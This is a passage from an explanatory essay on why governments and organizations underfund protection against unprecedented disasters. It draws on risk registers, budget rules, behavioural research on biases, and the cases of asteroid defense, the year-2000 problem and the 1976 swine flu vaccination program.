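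A later UK government progress report listed the register among publications showing the government's determination to improve resilience. The "disease X" entry corrects the excessive focus on influenza. But the 2026 guide still describes planning around one reasonable worst case for each risk, although it notes that more or fewer than half of the population might fall ill.

The government added seven risks to its register in 2026, several of them after real incidents (Defence Online, 2026). Reported cyberattacks on water companies led to an entry on attacks against the water supply, and the worldwide computer outage of July 2024 led to one on digital failures. The government evidently adds a risk more readily when it has already partly happened.

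### Where AI appears in the register

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. The UK government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem like climate change, rather than an acute risk that would need an emergency response. It assesses chronic risks by a different method in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them.

The officials responsible for each acute risk also have to consider whether AI makes it worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. None of the seven entries added that year covers an accident in which people lose control of an AI system.

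In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include such scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already had them in its own AI risk register, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A scenario in one department's register is less likely to influence anybody else's budget than one in the national register. Scenarios in the national register are scored, so ministers can compare them with floods and pandemics, and businesses and local emergency planners can use them to prepare.

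A department doesn't receive money just because a risk scores high in the national register. The Treasury sets budgets in separate spending reviews, where the department has to show what a particular measure would cost and achieve.

### Simulated disasters as budget evidence

*Enacting catastrophe* (Collier, 2008) traces how experts learned to estimate the damage from disasters that had not happened. In the method, which Collier calls "enactment," they imagine a particular disaster striking a real place and work out what it would do to the people and buildings there.

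American civil defense planners did this in the late 1940s to prepare for a nuclear attack. They had no record of an atomic bomb hitting an American city, but they had city maps and evidence of what such a bomb could destroy. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers developed similar models for natural hazards, which led to the ones insurers adopted after Hurricane Andrew. Others later applied the method to terrorism and proposed using the results to distribute federal money.

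Collier argues that people shouldn't dismiss these estimates as merely subjective, because enactment is a coherent way of producing knowledge. That is a fair description of the damage estimates, which other experts can check against the maps and the engineering, but the probability of the disaster has to come from another source.

Simulations are well suited to dividing a fixed budget, because the task doesn't require knowing how often attacks will happen. Suppose Congress has $100 million to protect two cities. Simulations estimate that an attack would cost City A $40 billion and City B $10 billion, and analysts think City A is twice as likely to be the target. City A then has eight-ninths of the expected loss, whether terrorists attack every year or once a century. If Congress divides the money in proportion to expected loss, City A gets about $89 million.

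A better division would also consider how much protection the money buys in each city, but that doesn't require knowing the overall rate of attacks either. Congress needs the rate when it has to choose between a budget of $100 million and one of $10 billion, and the simulation can't settle that choice.

### Why prevention loses to relief

Even with good evidence, prevention is at a disadvantage in the US budget process. When a committee approves a bill, the Congressional Budget Office estimates how it would change federal spending and revenue, usually over ten years. This estimate is called the bill's score. The $200 million measure would score as $2 billion of spending over the decade.

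If the disaster had a 1% chance each year, the measure would prevent an average of $5 billion in losses over the same period. But most of those losses would fall on households and businesses, so they wouldn't appear in the score. The government might also save money on disaster relief, but the score would normally leave out those savings because the relief would depend on a law that Congress hasn't yet passed.

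Disaster relief is often easier to fund than prevention. Appropriators usually work within a limit on total spending, so if they give $200 million to prevention, they have to take it from something else. After a disaster, Congress can designate the relief as emergency spending, which is generally exempt from the limit. The exemption is reasonable, since nobody knows in advance when disasters will happen, but it means a subcommittee may find it easier to spend $20 billion on rebuilding than $200 million on prevention.

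Congress has tried to correct this by tying some prevention money to relief. Under a 2018 law, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can set aside up to 6% of its estimated spending on major disasters to reduce the damage from future ones. More prevention money is therefore available after a bad hurricane season, but a danger that has never struck adds none because it has led to no relief spending.

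Most of these programs also need a new appropriation every year. A program with a 90% chance of surviving each annual decision has only a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, and critics can cite each year without a disaster as another reason to cut it. When Congress misses its budget deadline, the temporary laws that keep the government open generally don't allow agencies to start anything new. The British government sets most departments' budgets for several years at a time, which gives long projects somewhat more security.

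### What voters reward

Politicians might work around these rules if voters rewarded them for it. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness.

The study combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending in 3,141 counties. Relief spending was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood protection, training for firefighters and plans for earthquakes. The study compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national changes from one election to the next, so its results don't simply reflect that some counties flood more often or always favor one party.

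Doubling relief spending before an election raised the vote share of the president's party by about half a percentage point. Preparedness spending had no effect on that vote share on average, even though each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons. Relief often goes directly to individuals, while a flood wall protects a whole area. Journalists are more likely to cover a rescue than a drainage project. The wall may not stop a flood until after the president who funded it has left office, and even then voters can't see how bad the flood would have been without it. Voters may also care too little about the future, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since nearly half of the benefit comes within one election cycle.

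The study was observational, and politicians choose where the money goes. An earlier study that Healy and Malhotra cite found that political considerations motivated nearly half of FEMA's relief payments. Comparing a county with itself over time removes only the differences that stay constant, so some of the apparent reward could come from whatever else made the county attractive to politicians that year. The $15 return is also an average, so another dollar might achieve less if the government has already paid for the best projects.

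Advocates of protection against unprecedented risks can't use the $15 figure, because it depends on records of damage from floods, storms and other familiar disasters. The political problem probably applies to these risks too, since voters who give no credit for protection against floods, which they have seen, have even less reason to give credit for protection against something nobody has seen.

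Between 1985 and 2010, only about 3% of federal disaster spending went to preparedness, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021). The article also describes a later, more encouraging study, which found that people who opposed preparedness spending tended to lack information about its advantages over relief or to have misconceptions about them. A lack of personal experience with disasters did not explain their opposition. Officials can give voters information about a danger that nobody has experienced. But their most persuasive fact about flood defenses is how much money the defenses have already saved, and no such figure exists for a disaster that has never happened.

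## Which biases distort these decisions?

Voters who give no credit for flood defenses may be misjudging the danger, or they may just notice relief payments more easily than damage that was prevented. Psychologists call an error a bias when people keep making it in the same direction. Biases are easiest to detect when the researcher knows the right answer, so most of the experiments use gambles or insurance policies with known probabilities. Nobody knows the true probability of an unprecedented disaster, so applying the results to such disasters takes some judgment.

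### Biases toward spending too little

A consultant who has read about a danger may treat it differently from a manager who has run the plant for years without seeing it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this difference on 100 students in Israel. Half the students read a description of each gamble, including the probabilities. The others could click two buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

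One of the six problems resembled a decision about insurance. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, so the certain loss was slightly better on average. Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

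The students who clicked gave rare outcomes too little weight, partly because they stopped early. They typically tried each button about seven times, which leaves a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with a 10% probability. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* later combined studies covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and confirmed the gap, though its size depended on the type of gamble. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people had seen enough outcomes to know the true frequencies.

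No one has experienced an unprecedented disaster. If its annual chance is 0.4%, a manager has an 89% chance of getting through a 30-year career without seeing it. The experiment is only a rough guide to such cases, because the rarest outcome in the students' gambles had a 2.5% chance.

People may also know the probability and dismiss it. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) offered people insurance against very unlikely losses, with large sums at stake. Many would pay nothing, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. In an earlier experiment with smaller sums, people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40, an expected loss of 40 cents. Again, some bid zero and others bid far more than 40 cents, and the split persisted over 50 rounds. If a committee contains both kinds of people, its decision may depend more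 on which kind is in the majority than on the estimate it was given.

One explanation is that people ignore any probability below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) suggested this after laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. But in an experiment designed to avoid the flaws of earlier ones, Laury, McInnes and Swarthout found that people bought more insurance against the less likely losses when the expected loss and the markup stayed the same (*Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, 2008). So a low probability isn't enough by itself to make people ignore a danger. But an experiment makes people consider the risk, which they may never do in ordinary life.

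Ignoring a rare danger can be reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, point out that finding out the true probability may take more effort than a homeowner thinks it is worth. This excuse is weaker for a large organization. A $2 million study is cheap compared with a measure that costs $200 million a year, as long as the study could change the decision.

A near miss can also make people feel safer, even though it shows how a disaster could happen. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In a later experiment, all participants saw the same failure data, but only some also read a paragraph about near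 misses. Those who read it made riskier choices because they felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Near-miss bias can lead a manager to count a near miss as a success. The nuclear regulator's precursor program instead counts each one as a fraction of an accident.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's reaction to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deepwater oil drilling, and across levels of expertise. Two of the researchers also ran the original experiments, so independent replications would make the result more convincing.

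Evidence from one real evacuation is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996, Bertha and then Fran. Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina instead. The researchers found no evidence that this false alarm affected how people responded to Fran.

Other people take a danger seriously but respond too little to its size. In the expected-loss test, a disaster ten times as large justifies the same spending at a tenth of the probability. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) argue in *Music, pandas, and muggers* that people respond to amounts fairly consistently when they calculate a value, but respond much less when they go by feeling. A board that goes by feeling might spend similar sums to prevent an accident that would kill 100 people and one that would kill 100,000.

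People may also discount a disaster because others would suffer it too. In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, Manghi and Di Cagno (2026) asked people how much they would pay to remove a 5% chance of a catastrophic loss. Participants offered less when they shared the risk with others than when they faced it alone, although the probability and the loss were the same. The payments were hypothetical, so people might behave differently with their own money. If the result holds up, it matters a great deal for unprecedented catastrophes, since nearly all would affect many people.

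### Biases toward spending too much, or on the wrong things

People tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily think of examples, which psychologists call availability bias. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, looked for this bias in records of American flood insurance and 643 floods that presidents had declared disasters. Most communities already had decades of flood records, so one more flood gave homeowners little new information, and the price of insurance hardly changed. Even so, the share of homeowners with insurance rose by as much as 9% in flooded communities, then fell steadily until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years.

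Insurance purchases also rose in communities that stayed dry but received the same local television stations as a flooded one. The increase was a third as large as in the flooded community, and it was no larger in communities with a similar flood history. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, found a similar pattern using improved estimates of how many households buy insurance. Purchases rose by 7% in the year after a declared flood disaster, and the effect was gone after five years.

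Flood insurance purchases may return to normal after a flood because residents forget it or because people who never saw it move in. Gallagher found that purchases returned to normal faster in growing communities, which suggests that newcomers account for part of the decline. An organization with high staff turnover could lose interest in a danger in the same way.

The rise in flood insurance purchases may not be an overreaction, since most economists think too few homeowners are insured. The larger problem for unprecedented risks is that money and attention go to whatever happened last, so a new kind of disaster gets them only if something similar has been in the news. Several of the British government's recent additions to its risk register followed real incidents, which fits this pattern.

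Fear might also distort spending. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that people pay less attention to probabilities when the outcome stirs strong emotions. In their account, people react strongly when the chance of such an outcome rises from zero to slight, but only a little to further increases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described similar reactions to terrorism as "probability neglect."

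The original finding has replicated poorly. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, tested the prediction that an emotionally attractive prize would become more popular when it was uncertain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result as a failure, with a tiny effect (0.08 standard deviations) in the opposite direction.

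That test used attractive prizes, so it doesn't show how people respond to frightening losses. Makani et al. (2024) cite several laboratory studies in which people made worse decisions when the outcomes were emotional. In one, Swiss students said how much they would pay to avoid drug side effects such as memory loss. The researchers then used these amounts to compare each student's choices about side effects with their choices about money.

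In an insurance experiment by Schade and colleagues, multiplying the probability of a loss by 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay for coverage when that probability was ambiguous. Their worry affected the amount much more than how likely they thought the loss was. Someone asking for money to address a risk can therefore benefit from frightening the audience, even if the risk is 1,000 times less likely than another.

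### Do these biases survive in organizations?

Organizations can partly protect themselves against individual errors by paying analysts to calculate expected losses or having a committee ask for a second opinion. But experienced NASA staff still treated a near miss like a success, and insurance professionals charge extra for ambiguity even when standard theory gives them no reason to.

An organization can also make a bias worse through its promotions. Suppose 100 managers at separate sites save money by leaving out a precaution, which leaves each site with a 0.4% chance of an accident every year. After five years, about 98 of the managers will have lower costs and no accident. If the organization promotes them over colleagues who paid for the precaution, more and more of its leaders will believe from experience that the precaution is unnecessary.

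There is less evidence about whole organizations than about individuals. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the projects. Leaders may have talked more about safety when staff were already more alert, so this doesn't prove that the leaders made the difference.

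Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, suggests in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* that the success of the Apollo moon landings left the agency overconfident and careless. He also describes how enthusiasm for a project leads its supporters to exaggerate what it will achieve and underestimate its cost. Some may believe their claims, while others may know better but want the project approved.

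### Mistakes and incentives

People can spend too little on protection even when they judge the danger correctly. Suppose an executive plans to stay for five years at a company that faces a disaster with a 0.4% annual chance. A protective measure that costs $200 million a year would cut the chance of a disaster during those five years from about 2% to 1%, but it would also take $1 billion out of the profits that determine the executive's bonus. The executive may estimate every number correctly and still refuse to buy it.

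Copying competitors can also be sensible for the individual. If every company in an industry leaves out a precaution, a director who does the same can later defend the decision as normal practice. This helped TEPCO's former executives in the Tokyo High Court, which judged them partly by what other nuclear operators would have done.

Fear of blame can increase or reduce spending. An official may buy a conspicuous but ineffective defense against a familiar kind of attack, because voters would ask why it was missing if an attack came. The official has less reason to spend on a disaster that hardly anyone predicts, because voters are less likely to blame officials for being unprepared.

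*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that overconfidence will be common among AI companies because the industry is young and has many venture-backed startups. Even if people on average judge a technology's danger correctly, those who think it is safe are more likely to start a company that builds it, so founders could tend to underestimate the risk. Founders also have to attract investors, which gives them a reason to sound more confident than they are.

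One way to tell whether a decision came from a mistake or an incentive is to see what changes it. Better information should sway an executive who has misjudged the danger, but it won't sway one who would lose a bonus by acting on it. Often both explanations fit. When TEPCO's Sakae Muto asked for more study of the tsunami forecast, he may have given too little weight to a disaster he had never seen, or he may have understood the danger and not wanted to pay for a wall before the regulator demanded one.

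### What helps?

The best-tested remedy is to state the risk over a longer period. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, gave people a choice between paying a small sum for protection and accepting a 1% chance of losing much more. Some participants saw the 1% figure, while others saw the 26% chance of at least one loss over 30 rounds or years. One in 100 participants played for real money, starting with $95. The table shows the estimated share who chose protection in the first round.

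| Experiment | Participants | Told 1% | Told 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58% | 70% |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 77% |
| Flood insurance, with losses carried over between rounds | 1,051 | 56% | 68% |
| Flood insurance, with participants who live in floodplains | 1,019 | 72% | 78% |

The effect generally lasted through 15 rounds, even though people saw after each round whether a loss had occurred. It was smallest among people who live in floodplains, perhaps because most of them already chose to insure. For them, it also seemed to disappear in the round right after a flood.

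People bought more protection, but their decisions weren't necessarily better, because the price usually equaled the expected loss and either choice was reasonable. People who saw the 26% figure were also comparing a 30-year risk with the price of one year's protection. A fairer presentation would use the same period for both. Over 30 years, the $200 million-a-year measure would cost $6 billion and reduce the chance of a disaster from about 11% to 6%.

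A longer period also doesn't resolve disagreement among experts. If their estimates run from 0.01% to 5% a year, the equivalent range over 30 years is 0.3% to 79%.

Managers can make near misses more useful by describing them as disasters that almost happened. In three experiments, business students and NASA staff examined near misses more critically after reading messages that emphasized accountability, the importance of the project or the need to avoid risk. But in research on pilots, those who were accountable to supervisors learned less from dangerous incidents because they were less likely to ask what they could have done better. Organizations may therefore learn more if reporting a near miss doesn't count against the person who reports it.

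Organizations can also make long commitments while a disaster is still fresh in people's minds. Gallagher suggests selling insurance for several years at a time, or renewing it automatically, so that homeowners don't drop it as the memory fades. A government could fund a program for several years, although this would lock in the spending even if the program addressed the wrong danger.

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists possible reasons. This may uncover a danger that is missing from the risk register because it has never caused an incident, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. Support for premortems and outside review comes more from reasoning and individual examples than from experiments that measured what people later funded. For example, outside reviewers of the *Reactor Safety Study* correctly warned that regulators were neglecting some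 of its findings, but only a few months before the Three Mile Island accident.

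## Which unprecedented risks got funded, and why?

Despite these biases, organizations have sometimes spent large sums to guard against disasters that had never happened. In 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against a flu virus that had killed one soldier. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing their computers before 2000. NASA now spends about $300 million a year on asteroids that might hit Earth, although no asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history.

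### Asteroid defense

Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth from the number they see and the craters left by earlier impacts. Discover's *NASA Has the Asteroid Protection Plan, But Where's the Money?* estimates that an explosion like the one that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908 happens once every few centuries. Astronomers can also usually tell whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth in the coming decades, once they have found it and tracked it for long enough. A search therefore produces visible results even if no asteroid ever hits.

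In July 1994, astronomers watched pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 strike Jupiter and leave dark marks about as large as Earth. That year, the House of Representatives called for a program to find asteroids at least 1 kilometer across, large enough to cause a global catastrophe. In 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of them within ten years. NASA took 12 years, according to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 meters across by 2020.

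These events changed NASA's goals much more than its budget. The 2005 law came with no money (Dreier, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, 2019). For the next five years, NASA spent less on the search than on travel by its headquarters staff. The table uses Dreier's figures up to 2019 and NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) for 2024.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending on planetary defense | Project that the money helped |
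|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Searches with ground telescopes |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | A plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | A plan to move an asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | $157 million | DART, a test of deflecting an asteroid |
| 2024 | $296.7 million | NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids |

In February 2013, an asteroid about 17 meters across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of a 450-kiloton bomb. It injured more than 1,600 people, mostly with flying glass, according to Physics Today's *Effort in asteroid defense under way despite funding constraints* (2017). NASA's asteroid budget doubled the next year, but Dreier notes that the White House had already settled the request before the explosion. He attributes the increases of 2012 and 2014 to NASA's human spaceflight plans, because the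 agency's budget documents described asteroids as possible "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system."

Dreier thinks local interests helped DART too. Congress began funding it before NASA formally proposed it, probably because a Maryland laboratory needed a new spacecraft to build. This is an inference from timing, but it fits the record better than the idea that the Chelyabinsk meteor prompted the funding. Congress also departed from NASA's plan for NEO Surveyor. Popular Science reports that the mission needed $170 million for 2023, NASA asked for $40 million, and Congress provided $90 million.

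In September 2022, the DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its 12-hour orbit by about 33 minutes. The mission cost about $314 million, according to Dreier's table, which includes projections for the later years. It gave NASA direct evidence that a protective measure can work, but the result came from one asteroid, and deflecting a dangerous one would also require years of warning.

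International groups have agreed in advance how likely an asteroid impact has to be before they act. The International Asteroid Warning Network alerts governments when an object at least 10 meters across has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. A separate group of space agencies starts considering ways to deflect an object if it is larger than about 50 meters and has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years. In January 2025, an asteroid called 2024 YR4 crossed both thresholds, with a possible impact in December 2032. Its estimated chance of impact peaked at about 3% in February, then fell almost to zero within days as astronomers refined its orbit. *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (The Space Review, 2025) notes that small chances like this are common for newly discovered objects. Because the thresholds were already set, nobody had to argue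 about whether a 1% chance justified a warning, but the thresholds don't commit any government to pay for a deflection.

Congress gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $300 million for fiscal 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. If the rest of planetary defense received the $38 million in NASA's request, the total was about $338 million, or 1.2% of the NASA budget that the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports. The White House then proposed cutting NASA's science spending by 46% for 2027. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) compares this cut to an extinction. A congressional committee nevertheless supported $283.7 million for the telescope, AGU (2026) reports. Under NASA's 2025 plan, planetary defense spending would fall to $81 million in 2028, after most of the spending on the telescope.

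A rough calculation suggests that city-sized disasters alone wouldn't justify the present budget of $338 million a year. Suppose a Tunguska-sized asteroid arrives every 300 years, one in 100 of them hits a city, and each hit does $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is about $33 million a year. Justifying the budget requires including larger asteroids or counting the many years a finished catalog will remain useful.

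### The year-2000 problem

Early programmers saved storage space by recording years with two digits, so some software would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers could find the fault in the code, or set a computer's clock forward and see what happened. The Canadian consultant Peter de Jager publicized the problem in a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000." In Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history*, he recalls that people laughed at him at first. Politicians began to take the problem seriously only in the late 1990s, and President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American response in February 1998.

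By then, managers were under pressure from several sources. Congress's auditor had put the problem on its list of high-risk government operations in 1997. Bank regulators inspected banks' repairs, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told public companies in 1998 to disclose how ready they were. The date also ruled out waiting years for more research, as TEPCO had planned to do.

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) puts more weight on blame and lawsuits. An employee who argued for repairing less had little to gain by being right, but would be in trouble if anything failed. Jurors could easily understand the fault, and a company couldn't plead that no remedy existed, because complete repairs were possible at a price. The person who wanted to spend less therefore had to justify the risk, whereas with most unprecedented risks the person asking for money has to justify the request.

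The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the total cost of the bug at about $300 billion worldwide, while Quiggin cites a figure of up to $500 billion. He doubts the official estimate of A$12 billion for Australia because the federal government was more thorough than most organizations, yet its own program cost only A$544 million.

On January 1, 2000, the Y2K bug caused only minor failures, even in countries that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body had first met in February 1999, and the country had repaired only critical systems. A British task force had advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany around the New Year. The result puzzled some of the people who had led the repairs. "We expected there to be some significant blowouts," said Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international Y2K group, according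 to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

Defenders of the spending replied that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong, as The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued. Others suggested that late starters had benefited from solutions developed in the United States. Quiggin finds the first reply absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He also asks why, if the second is right, Australia didn't wait and copy the Americans. Waiting would have been sensible for Australia, but somebody still had to develop the solutions.

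Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available before 2000. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur in 1999. Nobody reported a failure in a critical system that year, so he concludes that the best estimate of such failures in 2000 was zero. But by the rule of three, no failures in 1999 is consistent with an expected number of up to three, which would imply up to about six in 2000. Also, many of the systems that worked in 1999 had been repaired.

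The strongest evidence is a survey in which over 70% of companies said they had experienced year-2000 glitches before the New Year. The public had noticed almost none of them. The fault was therefore real, but companies could usually fix it after it appeared. Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed vigorous repair. Italy's experience doesn't contradict this, because Italy did repair some of its critical systems, but it does suggest that much of the money spent on less important systems achieved very little.

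### The swine flu program of 1976

In January 1976, a new flu virus appeared among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. One recruit died, about a dozen others fell ill, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught the virus. Health officials looked for it elsewhere and found no spread between people. But it resembled the virus they believed had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

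*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary, describes how officials' warnings grew stronger as the news moved up through the government. On March 10, 1976, expert advisers met at the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these numbers. By March 13, CDC's director, David Sencer, had written a memo calling a widespread outbreak "a strong possibility." Two days later, though no new evidence had arrived since the meeting, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the White House budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976."

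The memo gave the White House two weeks to decide, because manufacturers had to order more eggs to grow the vaccine. It argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness." One presidential aide called the memo "a gun to our head," since a refusal would surely leak. President Ford announced the program on March 24 and by April 15 had signed a law providing $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country.

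The cost of the 1976 swine flu vaccination program was easy to defend. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts it at just under $500 million in 2006 dollars. At $10 million per life, the program had to save about 50 lives on average to break even. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, that meant saving about 2,500 people when one came. If there was also only a 2% chance that the pandemic would be as deadly as the one in 1918, saving about 125,000 people in that worst case alone would have been enough.

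This calculation supports making the vaccine, but the government also decided to inject it without waiting for a second outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that only making the vaccine was urgent. At the March 10 meeting, the adviser Russell Alexander had asked what evidence would lead them to store it instead, and nobody answered him. Sencer had a serious reason for opposing storage. Air travel could spread the flu within days, while a vaccinated person needed two weeks to develop immunity. But his staff made some doubtful assumptions when they studied storage, for instance that emergency clinics would close on Sundays.

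By July, months had passed without another outbreak, and most specialists thought the danger was shrinking. Ford asked whether anything had changed. The assistant health secretary, Theodore Cooper, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, so Ford continued. If Cooper had estimated the probability at 10% in March, he could have lowered it to 2% in July, but he had refused to give a number.

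Insurers had meanwhile refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. They worried less about large awards to injured people than about the cost of defending huge numbers of baseless lawsuits after 200 million injections, and they had no comparable record to go by. One insurance company president told Neustadt and Fineberg that if the public was really in danger, "the government should take the risk; it certainly could, we couldn't." Under pressure from Congress, the insurers tried to form a pool but couldn't find anyone to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. The manufacturers would not bottle the vaccine without insurance.

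As with nuclear power, Congress intervened. An outbreak of a deadly respiratory disease among American Legion members in Pennsylvania looked for a few days as if it might be swine flu. Laboratories ruled this out on August 5, but the scare had already revived a stalled effort to pass a liability law. Ford signed the law, *Public Law 94-380* (1976), on August 12. It required people harmed by the vaccine to claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The insurers could then cover the remaining risk, mainly negligence by the manufacturers, and they collected $8.5 million in premiums. Sencer and Millar believe the liability dispute convinced the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

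Vaccination began on October 1 and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, among vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, puts the increase at one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. An estimate from January 1977 put the risk of death at one in 2 million, which implies about 20 deaths. In a pandemic, the benefits would have far outweighed these harms. But only one new human case, in Missouri, had no direct link to pigs, and the government suspended the program on December 16.

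Sencer, who lost his job over the program, and his colleague Donald Millar still defended it 30 years later, arguing that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating people because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate. They also say CDC played down the comparison with 1918, but Sencer's memo gave that pandemic's death toll in the second item on its list of facts.

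### What the three cases have in common

| | Asteroids | Year-2000 problem | Swine flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable mechanism | Yes, astronomers can measure orbits | Yes, engineers could set clocks forward | Partly, since no laboratory could test how deadly the virus was |
| Visible analogue | Comet hitting Jupiter; Chelyabinsk | Smaller date errors | The 1918 pandemic |
| Deadline | Only for the searches, and NASA missed both | January 1, 2000 | Egg orders, then the winter flu season |
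| Owner | NASA | Each organization, for its own computers | CDC |
| Bounded cost | Yes, for each spacecraft | For each organization, but not in total | Yes for the vaccine, no for the lawsuits |
| Time from alarm to large sums | Over 20 years | About 5 years | 2 months |

In all three cases, people could point to a similar past event, and someone was responsible for dealing with the danger. Those approving the money also usually had a definite sum to consider. Funding came faster when the deadline was firmer. Good estimates of the probability seem to have mattered much less. Astronomers had the best estimates and waited longest, while the swine flu program got its money within weeks without anyone stating a probability.

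Three cases can't show that these features caused the funding. The table includes only dangers that got funded, so it can't show how many unfunded dangers had the same features. TEPCO's tsunami defenses had an owner and an obvious analogue in the tsunami of 1896, but the company still postponed them. Funding can also lead to an owner. NASA made planetary defense a separate major program only in fiscal 2018, after the planetary defense budget had grown more than tenfold. Factors that the table leaves out, such as NASA's plans for astronauts or American lawsuits, also helped each case get funded.

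### Why successful prevention leaves no evidence

After the New Year passed quietly, an official on New Zealand's year-2000 commission compared complaints about the cost to saying, "I wasted my fire premium because my house didn't burn down," Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. The comparison is a fair defense of the original decision, since a precaution can be sensible even if the disaster never comes. But homeowners know from other people's fires that houses burn, and there was no similar record of computers failing at the turn of a century.

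Suppose a manager in 1999 thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and was certain that repairs would prevent it. Once the repairs were made, a quiet New Year was guaranteed whether or not the danger was real, so it should not have changed the manager's 50% estimate.

Countries that made few repairs could provide the missing evidence, but its strength depends on how exposed they were. If a real danger would have given Italy an 80% chance of serious failures, the absence of such failures should lower the manager's estimate that the danger was real from 50% to about 17%. If Italy was already using software that American companies had fixed, its chance of serious failures might have been only 20% even if the danger was real, and the manager's estimate should fall only to 44%. Both sides can therefore accept the same facts about Italy and still disagree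 about whether the repairs were necessary.

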